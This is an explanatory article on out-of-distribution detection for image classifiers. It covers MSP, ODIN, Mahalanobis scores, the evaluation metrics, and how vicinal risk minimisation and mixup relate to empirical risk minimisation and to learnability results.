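# Vicinal risk minimisation and empirical risk minimisation for training out-of-distribution detectors

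## What out-of-distribution detectors do and how they are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that a trained model was not equipped to classify. An image classifier that has learned ten kinds of animal and vehicle will also assign one of those ten labels to a photograph of a house number or a square of random noise, often with high probability. An out-of-distribution detector works alongside the classifier. It scores every input and rejects those whose score passes a threshold, so that a person or a more cautious system can handle them.

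An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Experimenters have only samples from these distributions, so they treat held-out images from the training dataset as ID and images from another dataset, or synthetic noise, as OOD.

The best-known early detectors use an ordinary classifier without retraining it. In *Exploring Vicinal Risk Minimization for Lightweight Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) proposed changing how the classifier is trained. They replaced empirical risk minimisation, which fits the training points themselves, with vicinal risk minimisation, which fits a neighbourhood around each point, and tested whether existing detectors then worked better. Interpreting their results requires knowing the detectors, datasets and metrics they borrowed.

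### From logits to confidence

A classifier for $k$ classes ends in $k$ raw numbers, the logits $f_1, \dots, f_k$. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_i$, and that value is its confidence. Logits of 5, 1 and 0, for example, give probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007.

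This formula cannot assign any probability to "none of these", because the probabilities of the known classes must add up to one. It also depends only on the differences between logits, so 105, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 5, 1 and 0. An input that resembles no class still gets a confidence of 96% if one of its three logits is four units above the other two. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute such high confidence to the fast-growing exponential, which turns small changes in a logit into large changes in probability. When they fed random Gaussian noise to a network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), its average confidence was 91%.

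*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a theorem that partly explains why classifiers can be confident on inputs unlike their training data. ReLU units pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, so a network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, in almost every direction and under a mild condition on the weights, the gap between the top logit and the rest keeps growing and the confidence tends to 1. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and the line cannot continue indefinitely. Some classifiers do not fail this way. The same paper proves that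 radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training points, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest detector, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which uses $\max_i p_i$ as the score and accepts an input when the score exceeds a threshold. High confidence on foreign inputs does less harm to this detector if confidence on familiar inputs is even higher. MSP worked better than the 91% figure would suggest, because most real digits scored higher than the noise did. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" in their paper, and MSP was still a baseline "nontrivial to surpass" five years later.

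### Near and far

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark suite for detectors, divides out-of-distribution (OOD) data into two kinds. Near-OOD data differ from the training data only in what they depict, while far-OOD data also differ visibly in style or domain. For a classifier of animal photographs, images of noise and house numbers are far OOD, and a detector may detect them from their texture or colour alone. Photographs of a bird species missing from the training data are near OOD if they are in the same style as the training photographs.

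Five image datasets recur in the experiments:

- CIFAR-10: 32×32-pixel colour images of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100: the same image size and the same counts, spread over 100 classes that do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10.
- SVHN: 32×32 colour images of the digits in house numbers, in ten classes.
- TinyImageNet: objects in 200 classes, a subset of the large ImageNet collection.
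- LSUN: photographs of ten kinds of scene.

Experimenters crop or shrink TinyImageNet and LSUN images to 32×32 when using them as OOD data for a CIFAR network. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN is far OOD and TinyImageNet is near OOD. Yang and colleagues removed 1,207 TinyImageNet images because they show CIFAR-10 classes and so are not OOD. Comparisons from 2017 and 2018 predate that cleaning, so they may have counted it as an error when a detector correctly accepted such images.

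### Scoring a detector

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of out-of-distribution detectors. It changes with the threshold, and if 99% of the test inputs are in-distribution, a detector that accepts every input scores 99%.

The usual remedy is the AUROC, the probability that a random ID input gets a more in-distribution score than a random OOD input. Take six inputs with these MSP scores:

| | Scores |
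|---|---|
| ID | 0.99, 0.90, 0.60 |
| OOD | 0.95, 0.55, 0.40 |

Three ID and three OOD inputs make nine pairs. The ID image at 0.99 scores higher than all three OOD inputs. The ID images at 0.90 and 0.60 each score higher than two OOD inputs and lower than the one at 0.95. The ID image therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1, though many papers multiply these values by 100.

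AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the true positive rate (the share of ID inputs accepted) against the false positive rate (the share of OOD inputs accepted) as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the share of ID-OOD pairs in which the detector ranks the ID input above the OOD input. Only the ranking matters, so a detector whose scores all lie between 0.90 and 0.99 can still have a perfect AUROC.

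Detection accuracy at the best threshold is the average of the share of ID inputs accepted and the share of OOD inputs rejected, using the threshold that makes this average highest. In the example, a threshold just under 0.60 accepts every ID input and rejects two of the three OOD inputs, for an accuracy of (1 + 0.67)/2, or 0.83. This slightly overstates the detector's performance, because choosing that threshold requires knowing which test inputs are OOD.

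The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. Lower is better. With only three ID inputs, all three have to pass, and the OOD input at 0.95 passes too, so the rate is 33%. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID inputs. If the image at 0.60 had scored 0.50 instead, the AUROC would drop from 7/9 to 6/9, but the false positive rate would double to 67%.

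### ODIN and Mahalanobis distance

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN changes how the score is computed from a trained network without changing the network.

It begins with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax. This never changes which class has the highest probability for a single input, but it can change which of two inputs scores higher. Suppose a network with the classes dog, cat and truck produces logits of 10, 8 and 0 for a real dog, and 5, 2 and 2 for a foreign image. At $T = 1$ the dog scores 0.88 and the foreign image 0.91, so the foreign image wrongly scores higher. At $T = 1000$ the scores are 0.3347 and 0.3340, which are almost equal but in the right order, and the AUROC depends only on the order. At high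 temperature the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 6 for the dog and 3 for the foreign image. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. A dog photograph also raises the logit for cats but leaves the logit for trucks much lower, whereas the logits below the top one for an OOD image tend to be close together.

ODIN then perturbs the input. It shifts every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score $S$ of the predicted class:

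$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\big)$$

The gain in log score is roughly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Gradients tend to be larger on ID images, so ID scores rise more than OOD scores and the gap between them widens. The method requires a backward pass through the network for every input.

When a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with TinyImageNet crops as OOD data, ODIN cut the false positive rate from MSP's 34.7% to 4.3%. ODIN helped much less with near-OOD data. Liang and colleagues also trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and treated the other 20 as OOD. ODIN reduced the false positive rate on those 20 classes only from 84.1% to 81.1%, compared with a drop from 100% to 0.9% on uniform noise.

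Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, dropped the softmax and measured distance instead. Their method runs each training image through the network and records its features $h(x)$, the activations in the layer before the logits. It computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. A test input's score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

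$$M(x) = \max_c \, -\big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(h(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Mahalanobis distance measures displacement in each direction relative to the data's usual spread in that direction. If two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 1, a displacement of 2 units adds 1 to the squared distance along the first and 4 along the second. The full method also perturbs the input as ODIN does, computes a score at each of several layers, and adds the scores using weights from a logistic regression.

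Together, these extras raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 93.9 for the bare distance, which was below ODIN's 96.7, to 99.1. The logistic regression needs both ID and OOD examples to learn its weights, and Lee and colleagues gave it 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they then tested on. ODIN is also tuned on the OOD dataset used for testing. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that the original procedure searches for a separate $\varepsilon$ for each OOD dataset.

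To measure how much this tuning helped, Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison without OOD images. They instead tuned both methods on adversarial images, which are ID images altered slightly to fool the classifier. The AUROCs below (×100) are for ResNet34, a 34-layer convolutional network. MSP has nothing to tune.

| Trained on | OOD data | MSP | ODIN, tuned on OOD | ODIN, tuned on adversarial | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial |
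|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.9 | 96.7 | 86.5 | 99.1 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 91.0 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.0 | 94.1 | 93.7 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.5 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 77.2 | 87.6 | 83.6 | 98.2 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.8 | 85.6 | 81.9 | 98.2 | 82.3 |

Mahalanobis distance stays ahead throughout but loses much of its lead on CIFAR-100, and ODIN falls below plain MSP on both SVHN rows. Liang and colleagues had reported that the choice of OOD images for tuning hardly matters. Both findings can be true, because adversarial images differ from images taken from another dataset in more than their source. Anyone comparing detectors across papers should first check what data each detector had access to.

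### Outliers in training and outliers at test time

Tuning is a modest use of OOD data. Outlier exposure goes further and trains the network on them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the classifier's usual loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[H(\mathcal{U};\, p(x'))\big]$$

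The first term rewards the right label $y$ on ID images. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution $\mathcal{U}$ and the network's output on an outlier $x'$, and it is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all classes. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images. For CIFAR networks the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large scrape of the web, after the removal of any image that also appears in CIFAR. Using MSP as the score, the average AUROC rose from 89.3 to 97.8 on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1 to 87.9 on CIFAR-100. (Their false positive rates do not compare with the ones above, because they count OOD inputs as the positives: the rate is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. The AUROC comes out the same either way.)

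That result is interesting because the test datasets were different from the outlier dataset. A network that trains on SVHN as an outlier set and then rejects SVHN has learned to recognise house numbers. Rejecting a kind of input that was absent from both training and tuning is harder and closer to the task of a deployed system. The same distinction applies to methods that give outliers their own output class instead of a uniform target, as Ravikumar and colleagues' detector does.

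MSP, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and outlier exposure appeared between 2016 and 2018, and researchers have since moved on to other scores. Much of the current work is still post-hoc, meaning that it computes a score from a trained network without retraining it. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, for example, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) score an input by the curvature of a function of its logits, and set their one tuning parameter using only ID data. They test on networks trained on CIFAR and on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, and report results separately for near and far OOD. Their metrics are still the AUROC and the false positive rate at 95% true positives.

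## Empirical risk and vicinal risk

MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis distance all use the trained network without changing it. How that network behaves between and around its training images depends on the quantity that training minimised.

### Three kinds of risk

A learner chooses a function $f$ from some class of functions, such as all straight lines or all settings of a network's weights. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how bad the prediction $f(x)$ is when the right answer is $y$. Ideally the learner would minimise the expected risk, which is the average loss over the distribution $P$ that inputs and labels come from:

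$$R(f) = \int \ell(f(x), y)\, dP(x, y)$$

Nobody knows $P$. The learner has $n$ training examples drawn from it, and can compute the empirical risk:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the function for which this average is lowest. In 2000 Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, developed an idea that one of them, Vladimir Vapnik, had sketched in a textbook the year before. They started from the fact that the empirical risk is itself an expected risk, with $P$ replaced by a crude estimate:

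$$dP_{\text{emp}}(x, y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_{x_i}(x)\, \delta_{y_i}(y)$$

The symbol $\delta_{x_i}$ stands for a spike that puts all its probability on the point $x_i$. ERM therefore behaves as if the world contained $n$ inputs and no others. Vicinal risk minimisation (VRM) replaces each spike with a density $P_{x_i}$ spread over the vicinity of $x_i$, and minimises the vicinal risk:

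$$R_{\text{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \int \ell(f(x), y_i)\, dP_{x_i}(x)$$

Every input in the cloud around $x_i$ carries the label $y_i$. The simplest cloud is a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and training with it means adding fresh random noise to each image at every step. Other clouds encode knowledge about the task. If a slightly rotated digit is still the same digit, the cloud can stretch in the direction of rotation. Practitioners use such clouds when they augment a dataset with rotated or mirrored copies.

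ERM constrains $f$ away from the training points only through the choice of function class. A lookup table that memorises all $n$ answers and returns nonsense elsewhere has an empirical risk of zero. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) point out in *mixup* that the classical guarantee for ERM assumes a model whose size does not grow with the number of training examples, whereas practitioners build larger networks as datasets grow. According to Chapelle and colleagues, VRM can work either because the function class is small, as with ERM, or because the clouds together approximate $P$ well. In the second case, the class may even contain every possible function. With Gaussian clouds, the minimiser is then the Parzen window classifier, a much older method that classifies by a weighted vote over the training points, with weights that decrease with distance.

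### A Gaussian vicinity in linear regression

Linear regression shows exactly what the clouds do. Take $f(x) = w^\top x$ with squared loss, and replace each $x_i$ by $x_i + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, write out the derivation. The loss on a noisy input is

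$$(y_i - w^\top x_i - w^\top \epsilon)^2 = (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 - 2(y_i - w^\top x_i)\, w^\top \epsilon + (w^\top \epsilon)^2$$

Averaged over the noise, the middle term vanishes because $\epsilon$ has mean zero, and the last term becomes $\sigma^2 \|w\|^2$. So

$$R_{\text{vic}}(w) = R_{\text{emp}}(w) + \sigma^2 \|w\|^2$$

This is the cost function of ridge regression, which statisticians had used since 1970 to keep coefficients small.

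Consider two training points, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and a line through the origin with slope $w$. The empirical risk is $(1 - w)^2$, so ERM gives $w = 1$ and fits both points exactly. With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the vicinal risk is $(1 - w)^2 + 0.25 w^2$. Its derivative is zero when $2.5w = 2$, which gives $w = 0.8$. The flatter line misses both training points by 0.2, but its average loss on the noisy copies is lower. For example, if noise moves the input from 1 to 1.5, the label is still 1, but the steeper line predicts 1.5 and the flatter one predicts 1.2.

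Chapelle and colleagues note that for a curved function the penalty involves derivatives of $f$. A function that changes quickly near a training point will differ from that point's label somewhere in the cloud.

### Smoothing the data is smoothing the loss

The ridge result is a case of a general identity in the same paper. Let $*$ denote convolution, which here means averaging over Gaussian noise $N_\sigma$. Then

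$$\int \ell(f(x), y)\, \big[N_\sigma * dP_{\text{emp}}\big](x, y) = \int \big[\ell(f(\cdot), y) * N_\sigma\big](x)\, dP_{\text{emp}}(x, y)$$

The left side of the equation applies the original loss to blurred data, while the right side applies a loss blurred in advance to the original points. Both sides average the same numbers, so VRM is ERM with a different loss. The only new information about the world comes from the shape of the vicinal distribution around each point.

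The identity is easiest to see with a loss that is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for a wrong one. Suppose the decision boundary is at 0, with the positive class to its right, and $\sigma = 1$. A positive training point at 1 has an ordinary loss of 0, but its blurred loss is 0.16 because 16% of its cloud lies on the wrong side of the boundary. At 2 the blurred loss is 0.02, and at $-1$ it is 0.84. Blurring turns the step in the loss into an S-shaped curve, and a linear classifier trained on this curve is almost the same as logistic regression with a limit on the size of its weights.

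The blurred loss also determines where the boundary goes. Suppose the training set is one negative point at $-1$ and one positive point at 3. Every boundary between them has zero empirical risk, so ERM does not determine which one is chosen. Under VRM, each boundary cuts off a tail of each cloud, and the two tails together are smallest at the midpoint, 1. The midpoint is best however narrow the clouds are, so letting $\sigma$ shrink towards zero gives a different result from setting it to zero. For linear classifiers on separable data, this limit gives the boundary of the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), which is as far as possible from the nearest points of both classes. A Gaussian vicinity thus tends to push the boundary between two classes away from the training data.

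### Results on small samples

Chapelle and colleagues tested VRM with linear classifiers on two small problems. One was the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, with 589 examples of 30 measurements each. The other was telling handwritten ones from all other digits in MNIST, with equal numbers of ones and non-ones in training. They tried a single cloud width for all points and an adaptive width, which gives wider clouds to points with distant neighbours. Their test errors, in per cent, were:

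| Task | Training examples | Hard-margin SVM | Soft-margin SVM | VRM, one width | VRM, adaptive width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 11.3 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| Breast cancer | 20 | 8.3 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Breast cancer | 40 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Breast cancer | 80 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| MNIST ones | 500 | 3.34 | – | 2.79 | 2.54 |
| MNIST ones | 1,000 | 3.11 | – | 2.47 | 2.27 |
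| MNIST ones | 2,000 | 2.94 | – | 2.08 | 1.96 |

VRM performs best in every row. On the breast cancer data, its lead over the soft-margin SVM, which tolerates some errors in exchange for a wider margin, shrinks from 1.5 points with 10 examples to 0.3 with 80, as expected if the clouds mainly fill gaps between sparse data. The MNIST rows lack this stronger baseline. They compare VRM with the hard-margin SVM, which is the limit of VRM as the clouds shrink to points, so they mostly measure the benefit of giving the clouds some width.

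For a modern network, how the width $\sigma$ is chosen can matter more than the choice between VRM and ERM. Hanselle and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on test images corrupted with noise, blur, weather effects or digital artefacts. When they chose $\sigma$ on clean validation images, Gaussian VRM had an error of 25.0%, against 25.1% for ERM. When they chose it on kinds of corruption other than the one they were testing, the error fell to 22.4%. The corrupted images still show CIFAR-10 classes, so this experiment measures a classifier's accuracy, not its ability to reject inputs.

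Rejection was nevertheless among the original motives for VRM. In their introduction, Chapelle and colleagues mention anomaly detection and recognition systems that reject invalid patterns by assigning anything ambiguous or unrecognisable to a "garbage class". In such problems one class is compact and the other is widely spread, and they introduced the adaptive widths to handle this difference. Classifying ones against everything else has this structure, but the nine other digits were labelled in the training set, so the classifier had examples of what it was to reject. Chapelle and colleagues did not test it on a kind of input missing from training.

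### What the theory guarantees

Eighteen years passed before Zhang, Hsieh and Tao (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle*, gave VRM guarantees of the kind that ERM has long had. A generalisation bound limits how far the true risk can exceed the risk that the learner measured in training. Theirs has this form, with $C$ a constant that depends on the range of the loss:

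$$R(f) - R_{\text{vic}}(f) \;\le\; 4\,\Omega_v + C \sqrt{\frac{\log \mathcal{N} + \log(2/t)}{n}}$$

The bound holds for every $f$ in the class at once, with probability at least $1 - t$. The square-root term, familiar from ERM theory, shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows and increases with $\mathcal{N}$, the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class. Blurring does not increase $\mathcal{N}$ much, provided that functions with similar original losses also have similar blurred losses.

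The new quantity, $\Omega_v$, is the largest amount by which a function's average loss on real data exceeds its average loss on blurred data, over a set of representative functions. Both averages are taken under the true distribution. A negative value means that the blurred data are harder than the real data, so the training loss tends to overestimate the real loss and the bound is tighter than ERM's. A positive value indicates a badly chosen vicinity, though the bound can still be tight if the function class is simple. Under a further technical condition, a negative value provably becomes more likely as the clouds come closer to $P$. These results support Vapnik's informal argument.

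These guarantees are limited. $\Omega_v$ depends on the unknown $P$, so nobody can compute it exactly from training data, and the theorem assumes a bounded loss, whereas the usual cross-entropy is unbounded. A tight bound also limits only the gap between two risks, not the size of the true risk. In the example with two points, suppose the truth is exactly $y = x$ and inputs are always 1 or $-1$. ERM's slope of 1 has no error. VRM's slope of 0.8 has a true risk of 0.04 and a vicinal risk of 0.20, so the training loss overestimates the true risk, which is desirable under the theory, but the solution is still worse than ERM's. A vicinity helps when it resembles unseen data, but here it includes inputs that never occur.

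### Mixup as a vicinal distribution

Gaussian noise is a poor description of how photographs vary, and rotations and reflections require someone to know which changes are harmless. Zhang and colleagues proposed mixup as a vicinity that needs no such knowledge, because it uses the other training examples. Write each label as a vector with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere, and let $u_i$ stand for the input $x_i$ and its label $y_i$ taken together. The vicinal distribution around example $i$ is then

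$$\mu(u \mid u_i) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_\lambda \big[ \delta_{m_{ij}}(u) \big], \qquad m_{ij} = u_j + \lambda\,(u_i - u_j)$$

To draw from it, we pick another training example $j$ at random, draw a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and average both the inputs and the labels with that weight. Mixing an image of a dog with an image of a truck at $\lambda = 0.7$ gives an image in which each pixel is 70% dog and 30% truck, with a label of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for truck.

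The weight comes from a Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution. At $\alpha = 1$ all weights are equally likely. A large $\alpha$ concentrates them near one half, so almost every virtual example is close to a midpoint. As $\alpha$ goes to 0, the weight is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so each virtual example is almost a real one and mixup approaches ERM.

Unlike in a Gaussian cloud, a virtual example in this vicinity may lie far from $x_i$, anywhere on the lines that join it to the other training points, and its label changes along the way. Mixup thus trains the network's output to change linearly from one label to the other. With $\alpha = 1$, Zhang and colleagues cut the test error of an 18-layer residual network from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. On a speech-command dataset, however, the error of the small LeNet network rose from 10.3% to 11.3%. They also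 note that mixing only examples with equal labels did not bring the gains, which is relevant to the same-class mixup that Ravikumar and colleagues later used for detection.

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, showed that mixup, too, is ERM in disguise. They proved that the mixup risk equals an ordinary empirical risk on altered data with random perturbations that average to zero. The alteration pulls every input and every label towards the mean of the dataset:

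$$\tilde{x}_i = \bar{x} + \bar{\theta}\,(x_i - \bar{x}), \qquad \tilde{y}_i = \bar{y} + \bar{\theta}\,(y_i - \bar{y})$$

Here $\bar{\theta}$ is the average weight of the more heavily weighted example in each mixed pair, which is 0.75 when $\alpha = 1$. With ten equally common classes, the mean label is 0.1 for each class, so a label of 1 shrinks to $0.1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 = 0.775$ and each 0 rises to 0.025. A network trained on these targets learns to make less confident predictions. Detectors such as MSP rely on the network's confidence, so mixing across classes may help or harm them. The inputs also shrink toward their mean during training, so test inputs have more contrast than the network was trained on. Carratino and colleagues recommend applying the same shrinkage to test inputs and report that it improves accuracy.

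Zhang, Hsieh and Tao's only explanation of why mixup works is a remark added to their bounds. They argue that if the sample is large and $\alpha$ is well chosen, the mixed examples fill the gaps between real ones and approximate $P$ accurately, so mixup outperforms ERM. Their argument depends on these conditions. An average of two photographs usually looks like a double exposure, and it is not clear that $P$ contains many such images.

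### When mixup changes the answer

Mixup does not always lead to a different function. For linear regression with an intercept, Hanselle and colleagues prove that

$$R_{\text{mixup}}(w) = (1 - 2c)\, R_{\text{emp}}(w) + 2c\, \big(\bar{y} - w^\top \bar{x}\big)^2$$

where $c$ is the average of $\lambda(1 - \lambda)$ and always less than one half. The last term is the squared average error. An ordinary least-squares fit already makes the average error zero, so the function that minimises $R_{\text{emp}}$ minimises both terms, and mixup and ERM agree. The two-point example shows why. Every mixture of $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ lies on the line $y = x$, so the slope of 1 fits all the virtual examples too, whereas Gaussian noise moved the slope to 0.8.

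The agreement depends on the model and the data. In *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021) constructed a three-point training set that mixup can fail to fit. The points 0 and 2 belong to class A, and the point 1 belongs to class B. ERM with a small neural network classifies all three correctly. Mixup draws at random from nine possible ordered pairs. Two of these combine 0 with 2, and if $\alpha$ is large the mixture lands close to 1 with the label A. Only one pair, 1 with itself, puts the label B there. Around that point there are about two A labels for every B, so the network's probability for A should approach two thirds. The trained networks assigned class A at the point 1 a probability of 0.156 with $\alpha = 1$, 0.603 with $\alpha = 32$ and 0.650 with $\alpha = 128$, so they misclassified it at the two larger values.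 The mixtures responsible combine two points from the same class, so restricting mixup to same-class pairs would not have prevented the error.

The failure requires a training point to lie on, or very near, a line segment that ends at a point of another class. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if no training point does, a sufficiently flexible model trained with mixup classifies its training points correctly. Real images seem to meet this condition well enough. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training accuracy with mixup stayed within one percentage point of ERM's, even at $\alpha = 1024$, where nearly every virtual image is about midway between two training images.

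Two networks can make the same predictions on every training image and still differ on other inputs. On a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, networks trained with empirical risk minimisation separated the classes with an almost straight boundary, while those trained with mixup followed the curve of the moons. Such differences are why vicinal risk minimisation might help detect out-of-distribution inputs. Whether it does depends on how the network behaves far from the training data, which the vicinal risk barely constrains.

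### The two terms of a detector's risk

A classifier that can also reject inputs has two jobs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, put them in one formula by treating rejection as an extra label, $k+1$. If a share $\pi$ of the inputs at test time is OOD, the risk of a detector $h$ is

$$R(h) = (1 - \pi)\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{ID}}\, \ell(h(x), y)}_{R_{\text{in}}(h)} \;+\; \pi\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{OOD}}\, \ell(h(x), k+1)}_{R_{\text{out}}(h)}$$

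The training set is a sample from the ID distribution. ERM estimates $R_{\text{in}}$ by averaging the loss over that sample. VRM averages it over a distribution around each training example, which may give a better estimate. Neither estimates $R_{\text{out}}$. If no training example has the label $k+1$, neither principle penalises a network for never rejecting an input.

Suppose, for example, that one input in ten is OOD and the classifier never rejects. With the CIFAR-10 errors above, mixup lowers the total risk from $0.9 \times 5.6\% + 10\%$, or 15.0%, to 13.8%. It does not change the 10 percentage points that come from accepting every OOD input.

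The detectors described earlier avoid the need for an OOD label by thresholding a score. Vicinal training can change this score on OOD inputs because it changes the function everywhere. In the ridge example, the prediction at $x = 10$ drops from 10 to 8, though no cloud comes near that point. But this change is a side effect, and it can move the score in the wrong direction. Suppose there is one training point per class, at $-1$ and 1, with Gaussian clouds of $\sigma = 1$. Minimising the vicinal cross-entropy over all possible functions gives the Parzen window classifier, which assigns the right-hand class a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-2x})$. This is 0.88 at the training point $x = 1$ and more than 0.99999999 at $x = 10$. MSP would therefore rank the distant input as more in-distribution than the training data, even though the classifier minimises the vicinal risk exactly.

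The density of the clouds at $x = 10$ is practically zero, so a detector that scored inputs by this density would reject the point. The classifier doesn't capture this information because it learns only which class is more likely at each place, not whether any input is likely to occur there.

### When detection can be learned without OOD examples

A better method might learn to reject OOD inputs from ID data alone. Fang and colleagues, extending a 2022 conference paper, asked when this is possible in principle. They call detection learnable for a collection of ID–OOD pairs if, as the sample grows, some algorithm given only ID examples approaches the lowest risk its function class allows, at a rate that holds for every pair.

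If the collection contains all pairs of distributions, OOD detection is not learnable, because the two distributions may overlap and the same input can then be ID or OOD. Even without overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a 32×32 colour image can take $256^{3072}$ values, so the guarantee is of little practical use with 50,000 training images. The authors prove parallel results for AUROC and conclude that no detector will work universally. They also find favourable cases, including image tasks in which OOD images differ clearly from ID images in both content and style.

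Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use the same two-term risk, leave aside the classification of ID inputs, and draw a finer distinction. Detection is uniformly learnable if one sample size suffices for all pairs in the collection at a given accuracy. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always succeeds eventually but may need more data for some pairs than for others. In their results, the support of a distribution is the region where its examples can occur:

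| What one assumes about ID and OOD data | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Supports do not overlap | No | No |
| Supports are more than a distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | If the ID support has bounded size |
| No overlap, and ID or OOD data have a smooth density | Yes | If the ID support has bounded size |
| No overlap, and the ID support is convex | No (in two or more dimensions) | No |
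| No overlap, convex ID support, and ID data have a density | Yes | No |

The positive results come with an algorithm, or variations on it, that accepts an input only if it is not OOD under any ID–OOD pair that could have produced the training sample. With a gap of $\tau$, the algorithm accepts inputs within $\tau$ of a training example and rejects the rest. For example, if the training points are 0, 0.3 and 2 and the gap is 0.5, the detector accepts the intervals from $-0.5$ to 0.8 and from 1.5 to 2.5. With a convex support, it accepts exactly the weighted averages of training examples.

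These regions closely resemble the vicinities of VRM and mixup, but they are used differently. In VRM, a neighbourhood determines which label the learner should give nearby inputs and places no constraint on inputs outside it. Garov and Chaudhuri's detector also rejects inputs outside the neighbourhood. Where it starts rejecting depends on an assumption about where OOD data can occur, which cannot be learned from ID data alone. Their theorems cover the worst case within each collection, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind. That would fit ODIN's large gains on noise and small gains on held-out CIFAR-100 classes.

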